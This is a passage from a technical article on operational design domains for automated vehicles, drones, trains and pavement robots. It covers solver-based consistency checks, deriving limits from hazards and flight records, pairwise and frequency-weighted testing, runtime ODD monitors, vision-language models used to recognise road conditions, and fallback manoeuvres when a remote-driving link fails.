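The situation satisfies the included conditions but also matches the exclusion, so the solver reports it as incompatible with the ODD. Snow alone would not have excluded it. If the space had not been on the shoulder or in the lane, the assistant could have parked there.

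Rafie and colleagues also timed the tool on 10 to 5,000 situations, using one small ODD and one with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. The translation produced the expected outputs in 145 tests, and the tool worked on confidential specifications from a car maker.

The contradiction check can miss mistakes, because an ODD passes if even one situation meets all its conditions. Suppose the maker of the pavement robot adds a minimum speed of 4 km/h so that the robot doesn't hold people up. In rain above 2.5 mm an hour, the robot must now travel at no less than 4 km/h and no more than 3 km/h. This is impossible, so the ODD now excludes all such rain, but the solver can still find a dry situation that works and reports no contradiction. To find the mistake, the maker has to repeat the check with rainfall restricted to values above 2.5 mm an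 hour.

Missing readings can be more dangerous. If the parking assistant's COD had no value for the surface, the solver would be free to choose one, such as dry asphalt, and could report that the situation is compatible with the ODD even though the real surface might be covered in snow. It is safer to have the solver look for any value of the missing reading that would put the vehicle outside the ODD. If it finds one, the vehicle should not be treated as inside.

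A solver can't detect that a consistent ODD differs from what its maker meant. The rules in the fog example don't contradict each other, because they still permit driving in clear weather. A simple remedy is to test the ODD against a list of situations with known answers, as programmers do with software. A test case that listed heavy fog at 30 km/h as inside the ODD would have exposed the error.

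The main differences between the four approaches are these:

| Approach | Who or what reads it | What it adds | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | People | Fixed patterns for inclusions, exclusions and conditions | Those that a careful reader notices |
| OpenODD 1.0 | Software, then people | One data model for several file formats | With suitable tools, missing attributes and invalid values |
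| Pkl | Software, then people | Templates, defaults and permitted ranges | Values out of range, missing values, unknown attributes |
| VeriODD | A solver | Logic generated from YAML files | Contradictions, and situations outside the ODD |

A maker can combine these approaches. For example, the robot's team could agree on the limits in ISO's structured text, store them in OpenODD and then run a solver on them.

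### Joining and comparing ODDs

Machine-readable ODDs also allow set operations, such as combining two ODDs into one. ASAM's concept paper combines an ODD for highways at up to 130 km/h in sunshine with one for urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. The combined ODD has to keep each speed and type of weather linked to its road type. If software merged the attributes one by one, the result would permit 130 km/h on an urban road in the rain, which neither original ODD permitted.

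Software can also check whether a vehicle's ODD covers a town's TOD. If it does, no point satisfies:

x ∈ TOD and x ∉ ODD

ASAM's paper compares the two for an imaginary city:

| Attribute | City | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Traffic density | Low to high | Low to medium |
| Excluded road users | Lorries | Cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, fog, rain, snow | Sun, rain |

The vehicle can't operate throughout the city because it can't handle fog, snow, dense traffic or cyclists. ASAM explains that the difference in speed isn't another gap, because the city's figure is the speed of the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's figure is its own top speed. A vehicle limited to 50 km/h can share a road with traffic at 60 km/h, provided it can cope with traffic that fast. Software that compared the two entries just because both were named "speed" would report a false problem.

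### What the three machines share

The specifications for the van, the drone and the robot could all use the same file format, and one program could evaluate them. In 5 mm of rain and 14 m/s gusts, a dispatcher with all three machines on one screen would see that only the van can go at its current speed. The dispatcher needs no common taxonomy, because each specification is used to determine the same thing, whether the machine is inside or outside its operating conditions.

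The attributes overlap much less. Rain, speed and parcel weight can have the same units for all three. Gusts can too, but the limit should also specify a height. Wind usually gets stronger with height, so a gust of 11 m/s at street level doesn't show that a drone at 60 metres is within its limit of 12 m/s. "Surface" and "people" have the same names in all three specifications but are measured differently. Lane markings, flying height and kerbs each appear in only one, and real specifications would have many more such attributes.

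Few of the limits are the same. The drone and the robot both stop at 6 mm of rain an hour, but that is a coincidence. The drone's limit might come from water in its motors and the robot's from drops on its camera. A better camera cover could raise the robot's limit to 8 mm without changing the drone's.

OpenODD isn't tied to any one taxonomy, so programs can read files from different sectors, but the same term may not mean the same thing in each. If the van's file counts people within 20 metres and the robot's counts them within 5, a program can't use the two files to decide which machine copes better with a crowd. Car makers already have this problem within their own sector. Speakers at the seminar that Iggulden reports said that inconsistent readings of ASAM's own specifications had led to fragmented tools, and Richter complained that the industry still confuses ODDs with taxonomies, service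 areas and scenarios.

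## Finding the boundary and testing coverage inside it

The pavement robot's limit of 6 mm of rain an hour was invented, but the maker of a real robot needs a way to set one. It can start from hazards and restrict the conditions until the risk is acceptable, or start from records of conditions in which the system has already operated. The maker then has to test the system inside the limits, where there are always more combinations of conditions than anyone can try. These methods work in much the same way for a train as for a drone because they use attributes and values.

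### From a hazard to a limit

Louhichi and Sassi's procedure for trains estimates the risk of each hazard and includes in the ODD only the conditions where that risk is acceptable. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* applies similar reasoning to a single hazard, the loss of the radio link to a remotely driven car.

Suppose an automated car reaches road works outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who steers it through. If the link fails halfway, the car's own software is left in control in conditions it was never designed for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Companies now mostly decide where to drive remotely by network quality, but a mobile connection reliable enough for a safety argument is almost impossible to guarantee. The proposal therefore limits remote driving to conditions in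 which the car can bring itself to a minimal risk condition without the operator. This could rule out a road with perfect reception if the car could not stop safely there by itself.

### Small regions with their own figures

A single limit for a whole ODD has to suit the worst conditions in it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how impractical this can be, using the distance a car should keep from the one in front. If both travel at speed v, the minimum distance is:

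d = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/2b − v²/2B

Here t is the time the following car takes to react, a is its acceleration until then, b is the weakest braking it may manage, and B is the strongest braking of the car in front. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for cases in which the follower has the better brakes, because the cars could otherwise collide before either had stopped. These are some of their results in metres, for a speed of 90 km/h and a reaction time of half a second, with braking in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity:

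| Braking of the car in front | Follower brakes at 0.05–0.1g | Follower brakes at 0.3–0.4g | Follower brakes at 0.6–1.0g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| Over 1g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

The left-hand column shows roughly what a car can manage on ice. If a single figure were used for the whole ODD, the car would have to stay 727 metres behind the vehicle ahead even on a dry summer day.

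Koopman and colleagues divide the ODD into "micro-ODDs", small regions with their own bounds and their own safe distance. Engineers can prove that the distance is safe for each region and physically test the region's worst case. Adding a region is worthwhile only if it allows a much shorter distance in some common situation and the car can detect when it is in that region. Conditions in the region should also be fairly stable, or the region has to allow for sudden changes such as patches of ice.

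The proof applies only if the car picks the right region. If it mistakes ice for dry tarmac, it may leave about 40 metres when it needs nearly 700. Koopman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty remains, but they separate it from the physics so that engineers can distinguish what they have proved from what depends on the car identifying the region correctly.

A maker could also use the division to start small, first limiting the car to less than 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions and later adding regions where it has shown that higher speeds are safe. Kaakai and colleagues also partition an aviation ODD, but by kinds of data, such as edge cases and outliers, so each of their categories can span several of these regions.

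### Testing a locomotive with cubes

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) applied micro-ODDs to a simulated shunting locomotive in the Munich North yard. To keep the conditions as easy as possible, they used one route between two tracks, in sunshine, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., with no coupling to other wagons. They then split the route into four micro-ODDs, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complicated.

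The researchers used plain cubes as obstacles, with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres. The smallest cube represents the smallest object the system must recognise, and the largest is roughly the size of a freight wagon. They chose cubes because a list of particular obstacles, such as rabbits and bicycles, is never complete, and because the locomotive only has to detect whether something is in the way. Eight variations of the scenes, each run with six cube sizes and with no obstacle, made 56 tests.

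The open-source driving software had serious faults:

- It reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 metres but missed the largest ones, because its default settings failed to group their laser points into one object.
- It stopped for obstacles beside the track on curves, because its map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points.
- When the track was clear, it drove past its destination, because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

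Testing with more varied obstacles might have taken much longer to reveal that the software missed the big ones. Schäfer and Cichon also suggest using the method in farming, in aerospace and on roads. It suits a shunting yard especially well because the right response to any obstacle on the track is to stop. On a motorway, a car shouldn't brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a child, so it has to identify the object. Cubes also represent some obstacles poorly, such as hanging wires.

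### From records to a region

Experts may know the range of each attribute but not which combinations occur together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a way to build the ODD from recorded data. Each record is a list of numbers, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. The method needs records that count as inside the ODD and can also use records known to be outside it. The makers must also document a few settings, including the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake.

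The method then works like this:

1. Set some of the inside records apart for later, and remove duplicates from the rest.
2. Place a smooth bump on each remaining record. It has a height of 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide bumps and isolated ones get narrow bumps.
3. Score any new point by combining the heights of all the bumps there.
4. Check the score at each record known to be outside. If it is too high, shrink the bump that contributes most, and repeat until every such score is low enough.
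5. Use the records from the first step to set the lowest score that counts as inside.

With a single attribute x, the bump on record xᵢ has the height:

hᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²)

where wᵢ is its width. The combined score of N bumps is:

H(x) = 1 − (1 − h₁(x)) × (1 − h₂(x)) × … × (1 − h_N(x))

For example, a point where two bumps each have a height of 0.6 scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Support from several records therefore counts for more than support from one, but the score never exceeds 1. The order of the records doesn't affect the score, so an assessor can repeat the calculation and get the same region.

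Christensen and colleagues tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Earlier research had specified the ODDs, so they could check their results against them on a million test points for each part. They set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of valid records.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
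| Threshold score | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Share of accepted points that were truly inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Share of points truly inside that it accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method rarely accepted a point outside the known ODD, but it left out about two-fifths of the valid points in one case and more than half in the other because the recorded flights never included those conditions.

It was also much better at excluding holes in the data. In one test, the excluded region covered cases where the vertical separation was at most 300 feet and the closest approach was no more than eight seconds away. A convex hull, the shape made by stretching a skin tightly around all the records, wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from this region. The bumps accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the makers marked records there as outside.

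The choice of threshold matters more as attributes are added. In an artificial example with five attributes and 1,000 records, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points it should have rejected. Thresholds set from the reserved records rejected at least 93.6% of such points across a series of tests that included the five-attribute case. Most real ODDs have many more than five attributes, so a maker should not expect a few thousand records to cover the whole region.

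### Recorded does not mean safe

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the records show the conditions in which a system has operated, rather than those in which it is safe. The ODD therefore includes dangerous conditions if they appear among the inside records, and it omits harmless conditions that nobody recorded.

Suppose the pavement robot has crossed a flooded kerb 20 times without trouble. Even if one crossing in a thousand ends with the robot in the road, there is a 98% chance that 20 crossings will all go well. The method would treat these records as a well-supported cluster and put flooded kerbs inside the ODD. More data of the same kind would only make the cluster denser.

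The 10% setting doesn't protect against this, because it only limits how often the method excludes valid conditions. Wrongly including a condition is usually the more dangerous mistake, and the check in the fourth step prevents it only at points that someone has marked as outside. Those points have to come from hazard analysis, accident reports or tests.

The two approaches therefore work best together. Hazard analysis can place the flooded kerb outside the domain, even if the robot has crossed it many times. The records can show where the experts' limits are too narrow, as with the freighters that exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off in the aviation example. Christensen and colleagues similarly describe their region as one piece of evidence in a safety case and do not want it to replace expert knowledge.

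### Counting combinations

Once the limits are set, the makers need to know how much of the ODD their tests have covered. Suppose the ODD has ten attributes and they divide each into five values, such as bands of rainfall. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take more than 18 years.

Combinatorial testing requires fewer tests because it covers every small group of values rather than every full combination. In pairwise testing, each value of an attribute must appear at least once with each value of every other attribute. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 1,125 pairs of values.

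| What the tests must cover | How many there are | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every group of three values | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Covering every pair of values takes at least 25 tests, because any two attributes with five values each have 25 combinations and each test can include only one of them. Ten such attributes need somewhat more, since 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six attributes.

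Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. A van's camera might fail to detect worn lane markings on a wet road in low sun. The tests could include worn markings on a wet road at noon, worn markings on a dry road in low sun, and clear markings on a wet road in low sun, yet never combine all three conditions. Each test covers 120 groups of three values, so even 40 tests would cover at most 4,800 of the 15,000 possible groups.

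It can still be a good way to find faults. *ComOpT* (2021), a research tool that covers groups of any chosen size and leaves out impossible combinations, found many failures in the Apollo driving software, including cases where the car could hit pedestrians crossing the road or couldn't make a simple right turn. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes other work that used groups of three to test lane changes.

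Some measures combine several kinds of coverage in one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), for driving simulations, takes a weighted average of the coverage of single values and of selected pairs. It includes pairs because failures often come from interactions. With equal weights, tests that covered every single value but only 60% of those pairs would score 80%. A safety case should give the two figures separately, since the average doesn't show which kind of coverage is incomplete.

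All these percentages depend on how the makers divide the attributes. With six values each instead of five, the same ten attributes would have over 60 million combinations. Conventional testing divides an attribute so that all values in one band should give the same result. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) illustrates this with a car's brakes. If one speed band runs from 30 to 80 km/h, tests at 35 and 72 km/h should give the same result, and the band is too wide if they don't.

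### Weighting tests by how often conditions occur

A system trained on data will always make some mistakes, so its buyer usually wants to know how often it fails. Pairwise tests can't measure this directly. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. For Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7%.

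Testers often choose conditions from a classification tree, which divides each attribute into ranges. Wiesbrock considers trees too simple for an ODD and uses an ontology, a model of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations between them. An ordinary ontology can record a strict rule, but not that summer is usually warmer than winter. Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities:

1. Divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.
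2. Enter how often each class occurs overall, using weather records or railway statistics.
3. Describe the links between properties. A link can be a strict rule, such as no snow in warm weather, or a curve, such as temperature over the day, with a setting for how loosely reality follows it.
4. Let software calculate how often each combination occurs, keeping the overall frequencies and following the links as closely as it can.
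5. Draw test cases at random from the result, and replace each class with a number from its range.

The third step saves a great deal of work because the usual method needs a table of probabilities for every combination of linked conditions, and people would have to rewrite the tables whenever they divided a class more finely. The calculation works only if the links form no loops, so Wiesbrock's models still look like trees, with extra links between their branches.

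With representative tests, ordinary statistics can tell the makers when to stop. If p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate they expect, the number of tests should be at least:

n = (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

z₁ and z₂ depend on the risks the makers accept of failing a good system and of passing a bad one. Both are about 1.645 when each risk is 5%. To show a failure rate below 1% when the true rate is about half that, the makers need around 3,130 tests. For a limit of one failure in a million, they need about 31.5 million tests, which is realistic only in simulation.

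The evidence that weighting helps comes mainly from two experiments that Wiesbrock and Großmann describe. In one, they tested an object detector on images chosen to cover every combination of two, three or four properties. The larger the combinations, the less the images resembled the detector's training data, and the tests did not reproduce the developers' quality figures.

The other experiment used a program that classifies pictures of pedestrians, with a stated accuracy of about 95.5%. Giving every class equal weight produced a clearly different figure. Weighting the classes by frequency brought the figure closer to the stated accuracy, and including the links between properties brought it closer still. It made little difference whether the frequencies came from the data set or from outside estimates, which is encouraging for makers who only have rough statistics.

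However, all the test pictures in the second experiment came from the program's own training data. The result shows that good weights can reproduce a developer's figure, but not that the figure holds on a real street. Wiesbrock's 2026 work models a railway with signals, level crossings, weather, a station and a wood, and draws simple simulated scenes from it. It gives no failure rates for a detector, and a full trial on a particular AI system is planned next.

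Representative tests also contain few rare conditions. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 100,000 journeys, a set of 3,130 tests has about a 3% chance of including it. An average can also hide a common problem. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses light-skinned people on the track once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. Its average miss rate roughly meets a limit of one in 100 million, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately and drawing enough tests for each.

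A maker needs pairwise tests to look for failures in unusual combinations of conditions, and weighted tests to estimate how often failures will occur. The maker can also use the pairwise tests for that estimate, by reweighting their results by how often each class occurs, if it knows which class each test belongs to and has tested every class that occurs.

### Conditions missing from the list

Full pairwise coverage of ten attributes reveals little about an eleventh that nobody listed. *Setting AI in context* (2022) points out that the standard definition of an ODD doesn't specify how to argue that an ODD is complete. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that public traffic is an open world in which "almost anything can happen at any time". An ODD treats that world as closed by making assumptions about it. A smaller ODD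 needs fewer assumptions, which reduces the risk, but some may still be wrong.

The usual reply is that a list of operating conditions doesn't have to be complete at the start. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says confidence in its completeness should rest on continuous review by suitable people, during design and at fixed points after deployment. Reviewers need to look beyond the obvious effect of each condition. Cold, for instance, makes surfaces hazardous, but it can also affect the computer.

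This reply is reasonable for a slow robot on a quiet pavement, where the first encounter with an unlisted condition will probably do little harm. It is much weaker for an aircraft, because monitoring often reveals a missing condition only after the system has met it. Makers of fast or heavy machines therefore have to identify more of the conditions before deployment. They can also design tests that don't depend on naming every object, as Schäfer and Cichon did with their cubes.

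### When the ODD changes

Engineers must revisit part of the safety analysis each time they revise the ODD, because the ODD is one of its inputs. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes a method in which experts combine the ODD with possible malfunctions to find hazardous scenarios. If the makers of the pavement robot add snow to its ODD, a weak brake that was harmless on dry pavement may become a hazard.

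The number of tests grows as well. If snow becomes a sixth value of one attribute in the ten-attribute example, it adds almost two million full combinations but only 45 pairs, which five well-chosen tests could cover.

*ODD Change Management*, from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, distinguishes three reasons for changing an ODD. A company may expand a small ODD over time, move a system to another region, such as from Japan to Europe, or move it into a different field. For example, an automated vehicle that carries goods inside a warehouse might start delivering to another warehouse down the road. It would then fall under road-traffic rules as well as machinery rules.

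To avoid starting the analysis again each time, the institute developed a metamodel, a general scheme for what the safety documents contain and how their parts connect. It links each element of the surroundings to the hazards and safety requirements that depend on it. Elements from different fields can also share an abstract concept, such as "Humans at Risk" for both warehouse workers and pedestrians. When the ODD changes, a program follows the links and lists the elements and requirements that engineers need to check.

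For the warehouse vehicle, the program could find the requirement to detect workers and flag it for pedestrians too. Engineers would still have to notice that the workers, unlike a child on the pavement, wore bright vests and knew the vehicle's route. If no one recorded the vests as an assumption, the program can't link them to the requirement, and the old requirement may seem to still apply. Fraunhofer IESE, which sells related services, has tried its methods in projects on automated driving and mobile robots but gives no figures for how much work the methods save.

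Even if the ODD stays the same, test results from one place can be misleading in another. Suppose a shuttle has one failure per 1,000 trips in dry weather and six in rain, and both conditions are within its ODD. In a town where it rains on 20% of trips, the shuttle averages two failures per 1,000. Where it rains on half of trips, the average is 3.5, so an operator there can't rely on the first town's figure without reweighting it for the extra rain.

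## Detecting and handling an exit from the domain

Tests before deployment show how a machine performs inside its ODD. In service, the machine also has to notice when it is about to leave the ODD, early enough to respond. Its software repeats the same loop throughout a trip:

1. Measure the current operational domain (COD), the conditions around the machine now.
2. Compare the measurements with the ODD.
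3. Predict whether the machine will soon leave the ODD.
4. If it will, hand over to a person, restrict operation or reach a minimal risk condition.

Restricting operation is the mildest response. The pavement robot in the parcel example can stay inside its ODD in heavier rain by slowing to 3 km/h. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes earlier work by Colwell and colleagues that applies the idea to faults. If damage shortens a sensor's range, the car keeps driving within a smaller part of its ODD.

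### From a written limit to an alarm

The comparison is easy to automate when sensors measure an attribute directly. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors generated from a written ODD. A drone stood in for an air taxi approaching its landing pad, and a trained model was used to detect people on the pad in the drone's camera images. The model's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll of up to 10° either way. Outside that height range, people would look too small or too large compared with those in the training images.

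A modelling tool exports these limits as a YAML file. A script then turns each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data, and the monitor reports a violation whenever a reading crosses the limit. Whoever writes the ODD can also set warning limits inside these, such as 25 and 45 metres.

Someone still had to connect the ODD to the drone's data by hand. The ODD gives height above the ground in metres, while the drone's log gives height above sea level in millimetres. After conversion, the limits of 20 and 50 became 200 and 230. A mistake here would make the alarm wrong even if the written ODD were correct, like the scaling error in the aviation example that turned 20,000 feet into 2,000.

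Torens and colleagues checked the monitors against logs from real drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737 that they deliberately steered outside its limits. These checks showed that the triggers work on recorded data, but not that an aircraft could respond in time.

The time a warning gives depends on how fast the reading is changing. If the warning is set at 45 metres and the limit at 50, a drone climbing at 1 m/s has five seconds to respond, but at 5 m/s it has only one. Estimating the time left is therefore better than relying on a fixed distance. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents monitors that learn to predict, from a sequence of observations, when a system will exit its domain. The graded score that Christensen and colleagues calculate from flight records could also serve as a warning as it falls towards its threshold.

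A machine close to a limit may cross it repeatedly. If the drone hovers at 50 metres, every gust could switch the model's output off or on. A simple remedy is to switch the output off at 50 metres and back on only below 45.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested whether staying inside the ODD improves detection. They flew a drone over mannequins at an airfield, recorded 6,993 images on 12 flights and labelled a random sample of 587 by hand.

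| | All sampled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins the model found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of its detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

The improvement is large, but six of the flights were planned to break a limit, so the first column doesn't describe ordinary service. Even inside the ODD, the model missed 13% of the mannequins. A monitor can establish that the model is operating in the conditions its makers intended, but not that a particular answer is right. In these tests the monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so a person watching the video would have had to act on its warnings.

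### Conditions that sensors can't measure

Rainfall is much harder to check than height or speed. A common type of rain gauge measures in steps of 0.2 mm. In rain of 2.5 mm an hour, it takes almost five minutes to register one step, by which time a van at 50 km/h has travelled 4 km. The van also catches rain on its front as it moves, so the amount of water on its sensors depends on its speed as well as the weather.

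The van can measure road friction only when its tyres push against the road, and only at the spot they are touching. But its braking would depend on the friction over the next 30 metres or so.

Torens and colleagues give cloudiness and "urban environment" as further examples. They point out that an ODD can include cobblestones even if no sensor on the vehicle can tell them from concrete. In their view, a machine-learning component is unsafe to use if the system can't determine whether it is inside its ODD, either because the right sensor has failed or because the system never had one.

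One option is to use a measurable proxy for the attribute. An ODD language that Torens and colleagues cite lets the author define "light rain" by the size of the drops and the rate at which they fall. That still requires a sensor for the drops, so it may be more practical to measure how badly the rain degrades the image. In the flight tests, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images, then calculated four properties of each image. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) hardly changed, but the share of the image made up of edges fell. It was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in those from the comparison flights.

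A proxy needs testing in every environment where the machine will work. For example, a monitor that judges image quality by the number of edges may reject a sharp photograph of fresh snow because it has too few.

Outside data can fill some gaps. The drone's monitor calculated the drone's height above the ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the altitude given by satellite positioning. It also used a geofence, a boundary on a map, to keep the drone over the airfield, where the background resembled some of the training images. Road weather stations or other vehicles could report ice ahead of a van. Such data may be out of date, though, and a weather service can miss a cloudburst over a single street.

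If neither works, the maker can narrow the ODD to conditions the machine can check. A van that can't detect ice ahead could stay in the depot whenever the air is below 3°C. It would sit idle on many days when the roads were fine, and the limit would still need some allowance for bridges, which can freeze before the rest of the road.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. In principle, one such model could recognise cobblestones, worn markings and road works without a separate detector for each. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this with four models and no task-specific training.

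They collected 2,320 public photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions. Many of the conditions came from ISO 34503, and others from the development of automated vehicles. There were 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that are hard to read. The researchers left out pedestrians and vehicles, for which good detectors already exist. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each model named the right condition:

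| Model | All | Markings | Scenery | Signs | Trigger conditions | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 72 | 75 | 72 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 68 | 74 | 74 | 69 | 72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67 | 62 | 68 | 67 | 65 | 77 |
| Molmo-72B | 45 | 46 | 51 | 57 | 26 | 32 |

Llama 4 Maverick was less reliable on rare markings and small areas of damage. Molmo-72B had trouble counting lanes and recognising damage and bad weather.

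The wording of the request mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o scored 40% when it received all 232 labels in one list. It reached 73% in that trial when the researchers divided the labels among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, and told each to reason step by step. Other methods lowered the score. It fell to 22% when GPT-4o had to name the type of road and then choose among conditions that suited it, because a mistake in the first answer could rule out the right second one. Asking the model to check its own answers gave 36%.

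The best method used over 24,000 tokens (pieces of words) of instructions for each photograph and submitted the image five times. This process is slow and expensive for a car that needs a new answer every few seconds.

All four models did better on Mapillary Vistas, an existing set of street images with fewer and more familiar categories, such as buildings and standard signs. Each found more than 90% of the objects, but 29% of Gemini's detections and 18% of GPT-4o's were wrong. A missed condition can leave a car driving outside its ODD, and a false alarm can make it stop for no reason in dense traffic.

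Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a model that monitors the ODD on board by itself. They think it would be more useful for checking routes beforehand, when people can correct its mistakes. The photographs were also easier to interpret than images from real service, since most showed their subject clearly and in daylight. But all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones will probably do better.

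The drone's monitors have the opposite strengths. They rarely make mistakes when comparing a few numbers with fixed limits, but they can't recognise a worn lane marking. A company could combine the two approaches by having a vision-language model survey a route in advance and storing the checked results on a map. A simple monitor would then compare the vehicle's position with the map. This would work for lasting features such as cobblestones, but not for a puddle that formed after the survey.

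### When a remote driver loses the connection

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* would limit remote driving to situations where the car can reach a minimal risk condition without the radio link. The car's own automated driving system is seldom the right backup, because the car needs a remote driver mainly when it is outside that system's ODD.

The proposal is therefore to add a separate system that only has to stop the car safely. In one example, the automated driving system can handle a road with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather. A remote driver can take over in rain, because the separate system can still stop the car safely. Neither system covers snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer but not in winter.

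The remote driver may also reach the edge of this second ODD. If the car detects the edge, the driver can hand control back as planned, or the car can stop while it can still do so safely. If nobody notices the edge, or the driver deliberately continues, a lost connection could leave the car with no reliable fallback. The proposal leaves open whether driving on might be justified in an emergency, such as to get a passenger away from danger.

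*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is safe for a remotely driven vehicle to brake hard when its link fails. The study used drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit, and took about 186,000 starting scenes from moments when one vehicle was following another. For each scene, it assumed that the vehicle in front lost its connection and braked to a standstill, and calculated whether the one behind would hit it.

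In the simpler of their two models, the driver behind does nothing during the reaction time and then brakes at 3.41 m/s², a figure from road-design practice. These are the shares of scenes that ended in a collision:

| Reaction time of driver behind | Car in front brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Car in front brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 6.2% |
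| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 19.1% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 37.4% |

If two cars travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) brake equally hard but the car behind starts two seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 13.9 × 2, or about 28 metres. Many city drivers follow more closely than that. If the car in front brakes half as hard, the gap shrinks by only about 7 metres before the car behind becomes the slower of the two.

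Gentler braking doubles the stopping distance of the car in front, from 28 metres to 56. Nobody is steering the car as it stops, so the longer distance makes it more likely to leave its lane or hit something ahead. Researchers in Munich have proposed that the remote driver should always keep a path clear for such a stop, which protects whatever is in front of the car but not the driver behind.

The simulation is good evidence that hard braking can be dangerous, which is all Brettin and colleagues set out to show. Its percentages are not crash rates. Each frame of the recording counts as a separate scene, so one driver who follows too closely can account for many scenes. The simulation also leaves out how often connections fail.

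The later proposal avoids the problem only if someone can build the separate system. That system would need to perceive its surroundings and choose a safe path without human help, which makes it a level 4 system, as the proposal acknowledges. Stopping is still a smaller task than driving through road works, so the approach could extend a service a little way beyond the main system's ODD.

### Fallbacks in different sectors

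SAE J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition". That suits a car better than it suits the other vehicles:

| Vehicle | Problem with stopping at once | What it may have to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Traffic behind may hit it | Leave the carriageway |
| Train | Passengers are hard to evacuate from a tunnel | Continue to a station or open track |
| Ship | Wind and current keep moving it | Anchor, or hold position under power |
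| Aircraft | Most can't stop in the air | Fly to a landing site |

These differences determine how early the system has to act. If a condition is getting steadily worse, the system should respond while the reading is still short of the limit by at least:

m = r × T

Here r is the fastest rate at which the condition is likely to worsen, and T is the time from detecting the problem to reaching a minimal risk condition.

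Suppose gusts are strengthening by 0.2 m/s every minute around the three parcel machines. The pavement robot can stop within seconds, so it needs almost no margin. The van needs a minute to find somewhere to park, so its margin is 0.2 m/s. The drone is ten minutes from its landing site and needs a margin of 2 m/s, so it has to turn back when gusts reach 10 m/s, below its limit of 12 m/s.

For a train, the margin is often a distance. At 160 km/h, the train in the earlier example needs about 1.4 km to stop. If a 5 km tunnel lies ahead, the system has to decide at least 1.4 km before the entrance whether conditions will stay within the ODD until the train is out of the tunnel. The train takes nearly two minutes to travel through the tunnel, and it has to keep running safely for that long even if its obstacle detection has failed.

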